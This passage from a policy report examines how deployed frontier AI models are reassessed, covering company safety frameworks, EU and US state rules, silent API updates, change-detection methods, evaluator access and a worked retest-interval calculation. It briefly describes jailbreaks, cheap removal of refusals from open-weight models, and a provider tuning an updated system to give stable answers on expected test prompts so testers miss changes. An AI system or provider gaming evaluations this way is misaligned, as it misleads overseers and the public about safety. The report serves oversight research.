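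Stelling and colleagues rated written commitments, and they acknowledge that practice may differ and that scoring involves judgement. Even a company that scores 100% may not keep to its schedule. Another company may test its models every month without promising to, particularly now that breaking a promise can lead to a penalty. But outsiders can rely only on what a company has committed to, and an Illinois auditor will have nothing else to measure it against.

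### Intervals that companies have changed

Some companies have lengthened or removed the testing intervals in their policies. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also counts better algorithms, and at least every three months. An October 2024 revision extended the three months to six. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. The April 2025 version instead called for assessing new or updated deployments that might reach a dangerous level of capability. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in further training. The company dropped both figures in February 2025.

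These changes have a reasonable justification, since a separate compute interval may add little for the newest model when a company releases several models a year and tests each one. But customers may still be using last year's model, and tests of its successors do not show whether its safeguards still work. Stelling and colleagues found more generally that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. They note that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adjustment from a weakening of the commitment. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a justification for any material change.

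Anthropic replaced its policy again in February 2026, after the SaferAI rating, so the 100% in that rating no longer describes the policy in force. The third version requires the company to publish its overall judgement of the risk from its models in a Risk Report every three to six months. The old intervals applied to tests, whereas a Risk Report could rest on either new attacks against a deployed model or results the company already had, so the new interval may not mean a return to more frequent testing. Still, the company must restate its judgement on a schedule, which the EU Code's six-month report does not require for an unchanged model.

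### Safeguards get less attention than capabilities

The evaluation intervals mostly concern what a model can do. The 12 companies did worse on monitoring whether safeguards still work. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest, at 43% each, and six companies scored 10% or less. Google DeepMind allowed for updating its safeguards if post-market monitoring showed a need, but did not promise to test them with attacks at regular intervals. For models under its stricter safeguards, Anthropic's 2025 policy required staff to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was still within the accepted level of risk, and to review its performance "on a reasonable cadence". This is close to the Code's requirement that a provider state the conditions under which its justification would lapse. Both requirements are weak if the company words the conditions loosely.

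None of the companies scored above 10% on setting measurable targets for safeguards against misuse. Stelling and colleagues suggest that a company could, for example, require that fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts succeed. Without such a target, a company that attacked its model again would have no agreed way to decide whether the result was a failure. Ten of the 12 companies also scored 10% or less on tracking outside changes, such as more skilled attackers or cheaper elicitation.

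The policies are even vaguer about withdrawing a model that fails. OpenAI committed to halting development at its highest level of capability, but its framework did not address withdrawing a model already in service. Anthropic's 2025 policy mentioned withdrawal as a last resort. Both companies could also consider what competitors were doing when deciding whether their own safeguards were adequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped a pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate.

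Outside checks are unusual. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, committed to a yearly external audit of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic's 2025 policy provided for a third-party review about once a year, covering only whether the company had followed its procedures. OpenAI said it would have outsiders test its safeguards if it judged this necessary and good testers were available. All 12 companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings independently and without suppression. A company that commissioned a retest could therefore often keep damaging results to itself, unless a law required disclosure.

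### The regimes compared

The state laws in the table apply to large frontier developers. The company entries describe policies that the companies can revise, and state law sets the penalties for breaking them.

| Regime | What triggers reassessment | Fixed interval | What the company or regulator re-examines | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | Material events and planned changes | Six months for a provider's most capable models, but not if they are unchanged | The judgement that the model's risks are acceptable, with new tests where old ones no longer fit | Provider, usually outside evaluators, and the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
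| California: SB 53 | New or substantially modified model | Yearly for the framework; three months, or another schedule, for internal-use summaries | The framework; the model only before a release | Company; Attorney General can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York: RAISE Act (from 2027) | New or substantially modified model | As in California, but the state must agree to another schedule for summaries | The framework; the model only before a release | Company and a state office | $1 million, then $3 million |
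| Illinois: SB 315 (audits from 2028) | New or substantially modified model | Yearly review and yearly audit | The framework, and whether the company followed it | Independent auditor; Attorney General can sue | $1 million, then $3 million |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Not specified | None in the Act | Risks throughout the system's life cycle | Company, which reports to the science ministry | 30 million won |
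| China: generative AI rules | Important model update | Weekly for filter terms and monthly for test questions, under the 2024 requirements | Filter terms and test questions; the model after an important update | Provider and regulators | Suspension of the service |
| Anthropic: third policy (2026) | New, more capable models | Risk Report every three to six months | Overall risk from its models | Mainly the company | State penalties for breaking its framework |
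| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework (2025) | New or updated deployment | None | Capabilities and safeguards | Internal advisory group; outside testers if OpenAI chooses | State penalties for breaking its framework |
| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | New models; findings from post-market monitoring | None since February 2025 | Capabilities, and safeguards if needed | Internal governance bodies | State penalties for breaking its framework |

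## Whether the model in service is the one that was tested

A reassessment is useful only if the testers examine the system that people use. When they retest the imaginary model Heron in September, they send their requests to the name "Heron", and the provider's software passes them to whatever system the provider currently runs under that name. If the provider has changed that system since the first tests in February, the two rounds covered different systems. If it changes the system again in October, customers will be using a version that neither round covered.

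### One name, many systems

Companies mostly use commercial models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a model and receive answers. Each request names a model. Some names refer to one fixed version, often marked with a date. Others are aliases, which the provider can point to a newer version at any time. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered a model under the alias "deepseek-chat" since May 2024. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found ten documented releases behind that alias in nineteen months. DeepSeek published notes on them, so customers who read the notes could follow the changes, but an undated safety result for "deepseek-chat" could belong to any of the ten.

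Even a fixed version's behaviour can change if the provider rewrites the system prompt or adjusts a filter. Routing and compression are harder to notice. With routing, software decides which of several models answers a request, and a provider might use a cheaper model for easy questions or at busy times. Anthropic openly uses routing for some requests to Claude Fable 5. With compression, also called quantisation, the provider stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs faster and on fewer chips, which can alter its answers.

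In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then reversed it within four days, all without changing the model's name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that researchers who had evaluated GPT-4o a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied. Sometimes a model changes without the provider intending it. On three occasions in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of xAI's Grok with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the third.

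The same name can also refer to different systems on the same day. Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default to OpenAI's models, while OpenAI's own API does not. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API in April 2026, but Amazon's hosting service, Bedrock, listed it for another 143 days. If a provider stopped testing a model after withdrawing it from its own API, some customers could be left with a model that nobody was checking.

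### The Silent Updates scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall call an update silent if it materially changes what users experience and the provider does not disclose it. To find out how much an outsider could learn about such updates, they scored nine companies that offer their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) on 29 questions. These included whether customers can choose a version that will not change, and whether the safety report names the version the company tested. They also scored seven hosting services, which run other companies' models, on four separate questions.

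The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%, with scores ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The average depends on which questions the researchers chose and how they weighted them, so the answers to individual questions are more informative. All nine companies put a version number or date in their model names, and seven publish numerical safety results. But no company gave outsiders a way to match an answer from its API to the evaluation of the system that produced it.

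OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not specify which dated version produced them, although customers can request dated versions such as the one of 7 August 2025. Anthropic came closest to solving this problem. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company ran the evaluations on the final released version, which customers can request by name. Even so, some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but it means that a later tester could get a lower score from the released model even if the model had not changed.

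The companies' change notes are of limited help. Eight of the nine publish them, mostly to announce new models and prices. Only three or four (the study gives both figures) describe changes in the behaviour of existing models, and only two point out changes that affect safety. None of the seven companies that also run a chatbot discloses which dated version the chatbot uses. A regulator who sees a chatbot misbehave therefore cannot tell whether businesses using the API have the same problem.

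Providers could do better with existing technology. The hosting service Replicate identifies each model by a hash, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if the files change. A tester who records the hash can check a year later whether the files are identical. Together AI, another host, publishes how far it compresses each model, which none of the other six does.

One person did all the scoring for the study, using public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores. Nobody else scored the companies independently, so it is unclear how far another rater would agree. Meta's API was not fully open during the study. A low score doesn't show that a company changes its models secretly or keeps poor records, since it may have a complete internal history that it does not publish.

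### Detecting changes from outside

Outsiders can also look for changes in a model's answers. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 API services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to its possible first tokens. These probabilities fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so the team flagged a change only when the probabilities moved far outside a service's normal range. In laboratory tests on small models, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year per service.

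The team flagged 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, partly because most of the services it watched hosted such models. When the team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. The method cannot distinguish a new version of a model from new hardware or software, and only 23% of the services the team could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities it needs. A provider could also loosen a separate safety filter without being detected, because a filter that reacts only to dangerous requests would not affect the answer to "x".

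Chauvin and colleagues found no changes in OpenAI's 19 services, but Ristea and Mavroudis found that OpenAI's model names, including those with a date, were not stable enough to rely on. They studied the "fingerprint" that OpenAI attaches to its answers to identify the system behind them, collecting 69,600 observations across six model names over two months. Both findings may be right, because OpenAI could change its servers, and with them the fingerprint, while the answers stay almost the same. If so, a new fingerprint is weak evidence of a change that matters for safety.

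Testers who have the weights can run the model themselves and compare its answers with those of the service. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses this approach to detect a provider that secretly sends some requests to a different model. When a tenth of requests went to the other model, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, and it raised a false alarm on honest services at most 6.9% of the time. For closed models, whose weights are not public, *From Models to Services* (2026) explains that outsiders can only compare a service with its own past answers. They can therefore detect a change, but they cannot confirm which model is running.

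Providers could also supply proof that an answer came from particular weights. One method does this with a mathematical proof, but each proof can take up to 15 minutes, and the method has been shown only for models with up to 13 billion weights. Faster methods exist, but they also need the provider's cooperation.

All these tests are harder because honest providers run one model in several configurations. According to *CertClaim* (2026), existing methods either wrongly flag honest providers or miss modified versions of the model. *CertClaim* proposes that a provider list its authorised configurations, so that an auditor can check whether any of them explains the model's answers. For reassessment, a provider could likewise list the configurations that its safety judgement covers. The EU Code of Practice already requires part of this, since signatories must describe in the Model Report the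 versions on the market, how their safeguards and risks differ, and the system prompt. The AI Office therefore knows more than the public, and it could check the description against the provider's servers because its evaluation powers cover weights and hosting infrastructure.

### Three proposed triggers

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers to replace vague words such as "material" and "substantial".

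| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark results shift beyond a threshold, refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety questions, or the model gains a dangerous ability | Evaluate the model fully again under Article 55 |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts shift beyond a threshold, although the model's name is the same | Update its documentation |
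| Component | The provider changes a part such as the system prompt, a filter, routing, tools or the computing budget | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The researchers call their thresholds illustrative and give no figures. Any threshold would have to exceed ordinary noise. Zahran and colleagues, for example, changed only the date in the prompt and saw average scores shift by 2 points. The component trigger needs no threshold, which makes it the easiest to enforce. It would also let a provider repair a filter within hours of learning of a jailbreak and report the change afterwards. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to object to the cost, greater exposure to audits and loss of flexibility.

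A provider that knows the test questions could also train the model to give steady answers to them while its behaviour changes elsewhere. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a deliberate version, in which a provider tunes an updated system to match the old one on the requests it expects testers to send. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the questions regularly or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them secret, though they accept that this would only reduce the problem. New questions make scores harder to compare over time, and secret ones may not stay secret, because a provider can see every request that reaches its API. Signatories of the Code promise not to train on requests from outside evaluators who test a model after release, unless the evaluators agree.

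The triggers would not help with the imaginary model Plover, which stays the same while attackers improve. All three respond to a change in the system or its behaviour, and a new jailbreak changes neither. The Code's list of events for updating a Model Report does cover outside developments, so the triggers would supplement that list but could not replace it.

### Who can test a model after release

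Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent outside evaluators free access to a model after release. This includes the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse requests, if the company has one.

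Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that safeguards conceal the limits of a model's abilities, and that caps on the number of requests may prevent testers from getting statistically reliable results. Testers can use the product as sold to check whether a new jailbreak works, since attackers do the same, but they need the version without safeguards to find out whether better tools have made the model more dangerous.

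The Code also bars signatories from taking legal or technical action against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not disrupting the service or misusing private data. Signatories normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days. Stelling and colleagues gave none of the companies' own frameworks credit for a similar promise.

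The promise has limits, however:

- The signatory sets the selection criteria, and the Code does not specify how many evaluators are adequate.
- The Code provides free access but not funding, and nobody has to use the access.
- Access covers the most capable version on the market, so a weaker one that many customers still use may fall outside it.
- The signatory itself judges whether the exemption for similarly safe models applies, although it has to justify this to the AI Office.

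The third limit also affects testers who later want to repeat an evaluation. Charnock and colleagues recommend that outsiders keep access to older versions of a model after newer ones replace them, because otherwise nobody can reproduce the original result.

Researchers outside these arrangements have to follow the provider's ordinary terms of service. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restricted benchmarking, but only Cohere's terms mention it explicitly. They counted the other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) because those companies ban the use of their services to develop competing products, which they think could extend to benchmarking. They cite Anthropic's decision in July 2025 to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, a decision that press reports linked partly to benchmarking. An academic has less reason to worry than a rival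 company, but cannot be sure how a provider will apply its terms.

All five companies with these broader clauses have signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter, so they have promised not to retaliate against the evaluators they admit. Their terms may still deter everyone else. Abraham and Bucknall want a legal safe harbour for good-faith, non-commercial testing by researchers who disclose their methods and notify the provider. The non-profit Partnership on AI has also asked for safe-harbour rules in future versions of the Code and more detailed guidance on evaluations after release.

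Nobody appears to have published a survey of the access that evaluators had to models in service in 2026. Charnock and colleagues described evaluators' access in January, mainly for tests before release. Outside evaluators could usually send requests and read the answers but not examine the model's internal workings, and they had days rather than weeks to do their tests. AISI and Apollo Research, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

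The known cases from 2026 suggest that government bodies get more access than other testers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation could compare Fable 5's old and new safeguards, and AISI could run GPT-6 Astra without its cyber safeguards, whereas FAR.AI tested four models as they stood. The AI Office may learn more from the replies to its August requests for information. Members of the European Commission's Network of Evaluators joined by consenting at one of two workshops, and membership does not give them access to any model.

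Regulators therefore depend on what providers declare. The provider tells customers which version they are using, decides which changes are material and chooses the evaluators. Outside testers can correct a mistaken safety claim only if they know they have the version the claim refers to.

### Models that anyone can download

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can easily check that it is the one the testers examined by calculating the hash of its weights. Researchers can also study the model's internal workings and train it further without asking permission, which gives them deeper access than they usually get to a closed model.

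But the developer does not control what other people do with their copies. A user can remove the refusals, add tools or train the model for a new purpose, and the developer may never find out. A retest of the original file would miss all of this. Testers should therefore assume from the start that users will remove the safeguards, since AISI has found this cheap to do. A new jailbreak then makes little difference to the result, so the reassessment should concentrate on what the model can do with better tools, more computing time and further training.

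A failed reassessment would also have weaker consequences if Heron's weights were public. Its provider could take down the download page, shut its own API and ask hosting services to stop offering the model, but it could not recall or delete the copies people already had. The decision before publication is therefore the most effective one, and it calls for a wider safety margin because the provider cannot tighten the safeguards later. The Code partly reflects this. It requires safeguards to suit the way a company releases its model, and suggests that the company could keep the weights private at first.

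The Code's rules on updates fit open-weight models less well. A provider that publishes a model and never changes it could rely on the exception for unchanged models even if thousands of others modified their copies. Those who modify a model may not have to reassess it either. Abraham and Bucknall note that the Commission's guidelines include an indicative computing threshold for when a modification counts as substantial. Removing a model's refusals takes so little computing that it would probably fall well below any such threshold.

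The three proposed triggers do not solve this, because they assume that the provider controls the system in service, and Abraham and Bucknall leave open-weight models to future work. A retest could still be worthwhile if other people acted on the results. Hosting services could add filters or drop the model, companies could prepare for the attacks the model makes possible, and the developer could decide whether to publish its next model. Regulators could also place some duties on the large hosting services, which can change or withdraw what they offer, but this would not affect people who run the model on their own computers.

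Publishing one model can also loosen the rules for other models. Under the Code, signatories do not have to protect a model's weights against theft if anybody can already download a more capable model.

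## How often to retest: fixed dates, events and the cost of delay

Once a provider knows which system to retest, it must decide how often. Frequent tests cost money and occupy skilled testers, while infrequent ones give attackers more time to use unnoticed weaknesses. Engineers face the same problem with equipment that can fail unnoticed. Nakagawa (1980) studied a standby electric generator, which its owner must check often enough to limit the chance that it has already failed. Kaio and Osaki (1988) describe the general problem as balancing the cost of inspections against the cost of failures going undetected for longer. They describe a policy that Barlow and colleagues developed in the 1960s as the most famous solution.

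A simplified calculation of this kind shows which factors matter for AI models. Its figures are invented, because nobody has published a measurement of how quickly new weaknesses appear in an unchanged model.

### How long a flaw goes unfound

Suppose attackers discover new ways around Heron's safeguards, or flaws, at a steady average rate of λ a month. The provider retests Heron every T months, and each retest finds a given flaw with probability p. The provider repairs a flaw as soon as it learns of it.

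A flaw can appear at any time between two retests, so on average the next retest is half an interval away, or T/2. If p is less than 1, some flaws survive that retest. Finding a flaw takes 1/p retests on average, just as it takes six throws on average to roll a six. The first retest is T/2 away, and each of the other 1/p − 1 retests adds a full interval:

mean time unfound = T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

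With a retest every six months, a flaw goes unfound for three months on average if each retest is certain to find it, and for nine months if each has a 50% chance. In the second case, three retests in a row miss one flaw in eight, which then goes unfound for at least a year.

The quality of a test can matter as much as its frequency. Retesting every two months with p at 0.5 gives an average delay of three months, the same as a perfect test every six months. Heron's provider could therefore spend up to three times as much on each perfect test without spending more over the year.

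### The cheapest interval

If a retest costs C, the provider spends C/T a month on testing. The number of unfound flaws at any time is, on average, the rate at which they appear multiplied by how long each one lasts. If each unfound flaw causes harm worth h a month, the total monthly cost is:

C/T + λhT(1/p − 1/2)

The first part falls as the interval gets longer, and the second rises in proportion to it. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which gives the cheapest interval:

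T = √(C / (λh(1/p − 1/2)))

Suppose a new flaw appears every four months on average, each undetected flaw causes $100,000 of harm a month, a retest costs $600,000, and a retest has a 50% chance of finding any given flaw (p = 0.5). The cheapest interval between retests is then four months, with testing and harm each costing an average of $150,000 a month. If each flaw caused four times as much harm a month, the cheapest interval would be two months.

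A small departure from the best interval adds little to the total cost. Retesting every six months instead of every four raises the total by about 8%, while retesting once a year raises it by two thirds. *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) also supports simple rules. For a single structural component, inspecting at regular times, or whenever the estimated chance of failure passed a fixed threshold, cost about as much as the best strategy that more elaborate methods found. But engineers can estimate how fast steel deteriorates far better than anyone can estimate λ for a chatbot.

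An unchanged model can still need retesting because λ in this calculation counts what attackers discover, and they can make discoveries while the weights stay fixed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes an evaluation of today's models as valid until the next update, because the weights don't change while people use them. That is true of the weights, but assuming that no retest is needed between updates in effect sets λ to zero, which makes the lowest-cost interval infinite.

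The provider and the public may also want different intervals. In *An Inspection Policy Model for Production Facilities*, the owner earns revenue only while the facility is known to be working properly, so the owner has a direct reason to inspect it. A provider earns the same from Heron whether or not someone has secretly broken its safeguards, and much of the harm falls on other people. In the example above, a provider that counted only a quarter of the harm would retest every eight months, twice the interval that is best for everyone.

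### When nobody can price the harm

Nobody can credibly estimate the monthly cost of a flaw that might help someone make a biological weapon. One alternative is to choose a retest interval that limits how many faults are likely to be in service at once. The US Federal Railroad Administration published a method for choosing an inspection interval so that, with a chosen level of confidence, no more than a set percentage of units in service have failed. The method requires an estimate of how often units fail, but not of what a failure costs.

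The same approach gives much shorter intervals for Heron. If the provider wanted a 90% chance that no unfound flaw existed just before each retest, it would have to retest about every six days. If it retested every six months, it should expect three unfound flaws by the time each retest began.

The failure rate may also be unknown. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* includes a minimax solution for that case, the schedule that does best under the worst assumption about failures. A regulator could treat λ the same way, and would probably test more often than a provider relying on an optimistic estimate.

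### What event triggers add

So far every flaw has had to wait for a scheduled retest. In practice, researchers publish many jailbreaks or report them to the provider, which can then respond at once. Suppose that 80% of flaws become public this way and the provider deals with each within half a month, while the other 20% stay secret until a retest finds them. With six-monthly retests and p at 0.5, the average time falls from nine months to 2.2:

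0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.2

| Retest every | Average if p = 1 | Average if p = 0.5 | Average if p = 0.5 and 80% of flaws become public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 1.3 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 9 months | 2.2 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 18 months | 4 months |
| 36 months | 18 months | 54 months | 11.2 months |

Secret flaws account for 1.8 of the remaining 2.2 months of delay. If the provider responded instantly to every public jailbreak, the average delay would fall only to 1.8 months, while retesting every three months would reduce it to 1.3.

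Without scheduled retests, the secret flaws in this calculation would stay open until the provider withdrew the model. A public attack triggers a retest, but a secret attack gives the provider no event to respond to, so only a scheduled test can find it. For real providers, monitoring and bug bounties uncover some secret flaws and so raise the 80%. The imaginary model Plover has no scheduled retests under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, because the six-month report does not apply while the model stays unchanged.

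Event triggers also weaken the case for frequent scheduled retests, because they leave fewer flaws for those retests to find. In the $600,000 example, the cheapest interval rises from four months to about nine, assuming that a secret flaw does as much harm as a public one. But people who keep an attack secret are more likely to be using it. If secret flaws were five times as harmful as originally estimated, the cheapest interval would return to four months.

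### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that flaws appear at a constant rate, but they may come in bursts, such as just after release, when many people start probing the model, or after somebody publishes a technique that works on many models. If flaws appear four times as often in the first few months, the formula gives a testing rate twice as high for that period. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* covers such cases by letting the number of checks per month vary over time. European rules for medicines also require more frequent safety reports in the first years after approval. A burst that follows a published technique is easy to notice, so it would be better to retest when the technique appears than on a fixed date.

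Instant repair is unrealistic too. If the provider needs two months to understand and repair a flaw, the average delay rises from nine months to 11. The cheapest testing interval stays the same, because the extra two months don't depend on how often the provider tests. Faster repair would shorten the delay for every flaw, public or secret. Existing copies of a downloadable model never get the repair.

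The harm from a flaw may also not grow in proportion to the time it stays open. A single use could be enough for a disaster, but if that is unlikely in any given month, the risk still grows roughly in proportion to time and the calculation remains a fair guide. If attackers use a flaw within days of finding it, most of the harm happens before any retest, and the provider would gain more from a wide safety margin at release or tighter limits on access. If a technique instead spreads slowly from one group to many, the few flaws that survive several retests would do most of the damage, so the provider should test more often than the formula suggests.

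The calculation uses the same p for every retest, even for flaws that earlier retests missed. This is unlikely to be accurate if the same team runs the same attacks each time. Suppose a team's methods can find only half of all flaws. The team would score 0.5 in a trial with planted flaws, but it would find that half at the next retest and never find the others, however often it tested. Retests therefore need new attacks and sometimes new people.

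### How long a good test takes

The Code's 20 business days for most evaluations are about a month, so a provider that retested monthly would be testing continuously, and a full retest every six days would be impossible. Even if event triggers left only secret flaws to be found by scheduled retests, keeping a 90% chance that Heron had no undiscovered secret flaw would mean retesting it about once a month. Full evaluations cannot meet a standard that strict, so the provider would need automated tests between them.

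Testing also adds to the delay. If a flaw is found and repaired only when the month-long evaluation ends, the average delay rises from nine months to ten.

Running shorter tests more often may gain little. Outside testers with more time can design their own methods, rerun tests and correct mistakes, though a long evaluation also ties up the provider's staff. If Heron's provider retested every three months instead of every six, and the hurried tests lowered p from 0.5 to 0.3, the average would fall only from 9 months to 8.5, with twice as many tests. This is a realistic concern because outside testers have often had only days with a model before its release.

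### Certificates for unchanged products

The EU cybersecurity certification scheme EUCC has an explicit procedure for unchanged products that face new attacks. It covers products such as passport chips, payment terminals and devices that store cryptographic keys. A specialised laboratory tests the product, and a certification body issues the certificate. A certificate lasts at most five years unless a national authority approves a longer period (consolidated regulation, European Union, 2025).

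Annex IV of the regulation provides for reassessment when the "threat environment" of an unchanged product changes. The certificate holder can also ask the certification body for a review that repeats the vulnerability tests, to confirm that the product resists current attacks. The laboratory that did the previous evaluation does the reassessment, reusing results that still apply and concentrating on the parts that the new threats may have affected. The certification body reviews the laboratory's updated report, and the outcome goes to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, for publication.

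*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), a December 2025 amendment, clarified what happens after a reassessment. If the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues a new one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue a new one with a different scope. A laboratory that starts a reassessment must also use the scheme's current technical documents, including those for rating attacks on smart cards, even if the original test used older ones.

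The event trigger is vague, however. The regulation calls for a request "where there is a need" to assess new threats, but doesn't specify when that need arises or how soon the request must follow. The certificate holder and the certification body must both monitor reports of vulnerabilities, and the body may open a review for "justified reasons". This wording is about as open to dispute as "materially" in the Code.

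Two other provisions partly make up for this. Certificates expire, and national authorities must sample at least 4% of them every year, chosen by risk assessment. An authority can ask for a reassessment of any product in the sample, even if nobody has reported a problem. If authorities chose 4% at random each year, a five-year certificate would have about an 18% chance of being sampled at least once. Choosing by risk raises that chance for the products judged riskiest.

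The AI Office could use its power to evaluate models to sample deployed ones in the same way, including those that have not changed. Providers could not prepare for a particular date. But the Code's safety chapter is meant for so few providers that a 4% sample might amount to less than one model a year. The AI Office would have to test a much larger share.

EUCC's rule on laboratories would suit AI models less well. Using the same laboratory saves money, because its staff know the product and can reuse their work, but they may also miss the same flaw twice. EUCC's rule on repairs is more useful for AI models. The European Commission's amendment gives fixing an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change, which needs a new evaluation. But if the certificate covers an approved patching procedure, the holder may release a fix for a critical vulnerability while the laboratory evaluates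 it. The holder has five working days to submit the fix. An AI provider could repair a filter on the same terms, so that users are protected quickly and the repair is still tested.

The comparison has limits because an EUCC certificate must define the product's scope and boundaries. This is feasible for a passport chip, but a general-purpose model has no fixed purpose, and its customers keep connecting it to new tools.

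### Attacks on live banking systems

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial institutions selected by the authorities to carry out threat-led penetration testing at least every three years (Article 26, reproduced in Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT*, 2022). In these tests, a team imitates the methods of real attackers. The authority may ask for more or fewer tests, depending on the institution's risk profile and circumstances.

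Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26* requires each test to cover several or all of the institution's critical or important functions, and testers must attack the live systems that support them. This avoids one difficulty in testing AI models, because the testers attack whatever customers are using that day. The European Commission based its detailed standards for these tests on TIBER-EU, a European framework for simulated attacks on financial institutions.

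These tests take far longer than the Code's 20 business days. *DORA Article 26*, an unofficial guide from DORA TLPT, gives a minimum of 12 weeks, or about 60 business days, for the active attack. The attackers' report is due within four weeks of the attack's end. The institution also has ten weeks for its defenders to write their own report and work through the attack with the attackers.

By the simple calculation, testing every three years would leave the average flaw unfound for 18 months even if the test were perfect, and for four and a half years if p were 0.5. DORA also requires cheaper, more frequent tests, which fill part of the gap. FMA's *DORA*, guidance from Austria's financial regulator, lists testing after larger changes, incidents and upgrades, and testing at least once a year for critical systems and services.

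The Code's lighter tests and full assessments follow a similar pattern, but the Code sets no minimum frequency for the lighter tests. DORA's three-year requirement applies even to institutions that have not changed their systems, although the authority can lengthen the interval. Three years would be too long for most AI models, since many providers replace their best model within a year.

### Safety cases that never close

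A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and describe it as a document that lasts throughout a system's life. Supporters want AI developers to write safety cases and revise them as evidence comes in, which would partly remove the need to choose between retesting on fixed dates and retesting after certain events.

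The idea of reassessing a system while it is in use predates today's AI models. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) credits Denney, Pai and Habli with coining the term "dynamic safety cases" for arguments that engineers keep up to date during a system's use. It also describes UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous systems that requires developers to use safety performance indicators. These are measurements tied to particular claims in the safety case, so a bad reading shows which claim may have failed. The developer then has to reduce the increased risk.

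Heron's provider might claim that its filters stop nearly all requests for help with cyberattacks. It could check this every week by having staff review a random sample of conversations and count the harmful answers that got through. If the count rose above a threshold, the provider could no longer rely on the claim until it had investigated. This is more precise than waiting for someone to decide that an event is material, because the provider sets the threshold in advance.

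*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) provides a template for safety cases that includes alert thresholds, incident trends and a comparison of each new version with the previous one. Every piece of evidence must have a date and a link to earlier versions, which would help a later tester find out exactly what the first team examined. However, the template is designed to deal with changes that developers make to their systems through retraining, new tools and other updates. If attackers improved while the system stayed the same, only incidents or the performance measurements would reveal it.

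Those measurements depend on what monitoring can detect. A secret jailbreak that makes a harmful request look harmless to both filters and reviewers would not change the weekly count. In the calculation, better indicators might raise the share of flaws handled within half a month from 80% to 90%, which would cut the average from 2.2 months to 1.35. The remaining 10% would still wait for the next retest. A safety case could address this by giving its evidence an expiry date. For example, Heron's provider could state that its claim about the filters lapses six months after the last attack by outside testers, even if every indicator looks normal.

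Nobody has yet settled how such updating should work for AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends updating the safety case after deployment and stating the conditions for an update, but leaves the timing and method to further research. It also warns that developers will struggle to predict harm because these models have opaque inner workings and open-ended uses.

OpenAI has begun to adopt safety cases, starting with training. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because models become harder to analyse rigorously with each new level of capability. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models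 safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover models in use, inside or outside the company.

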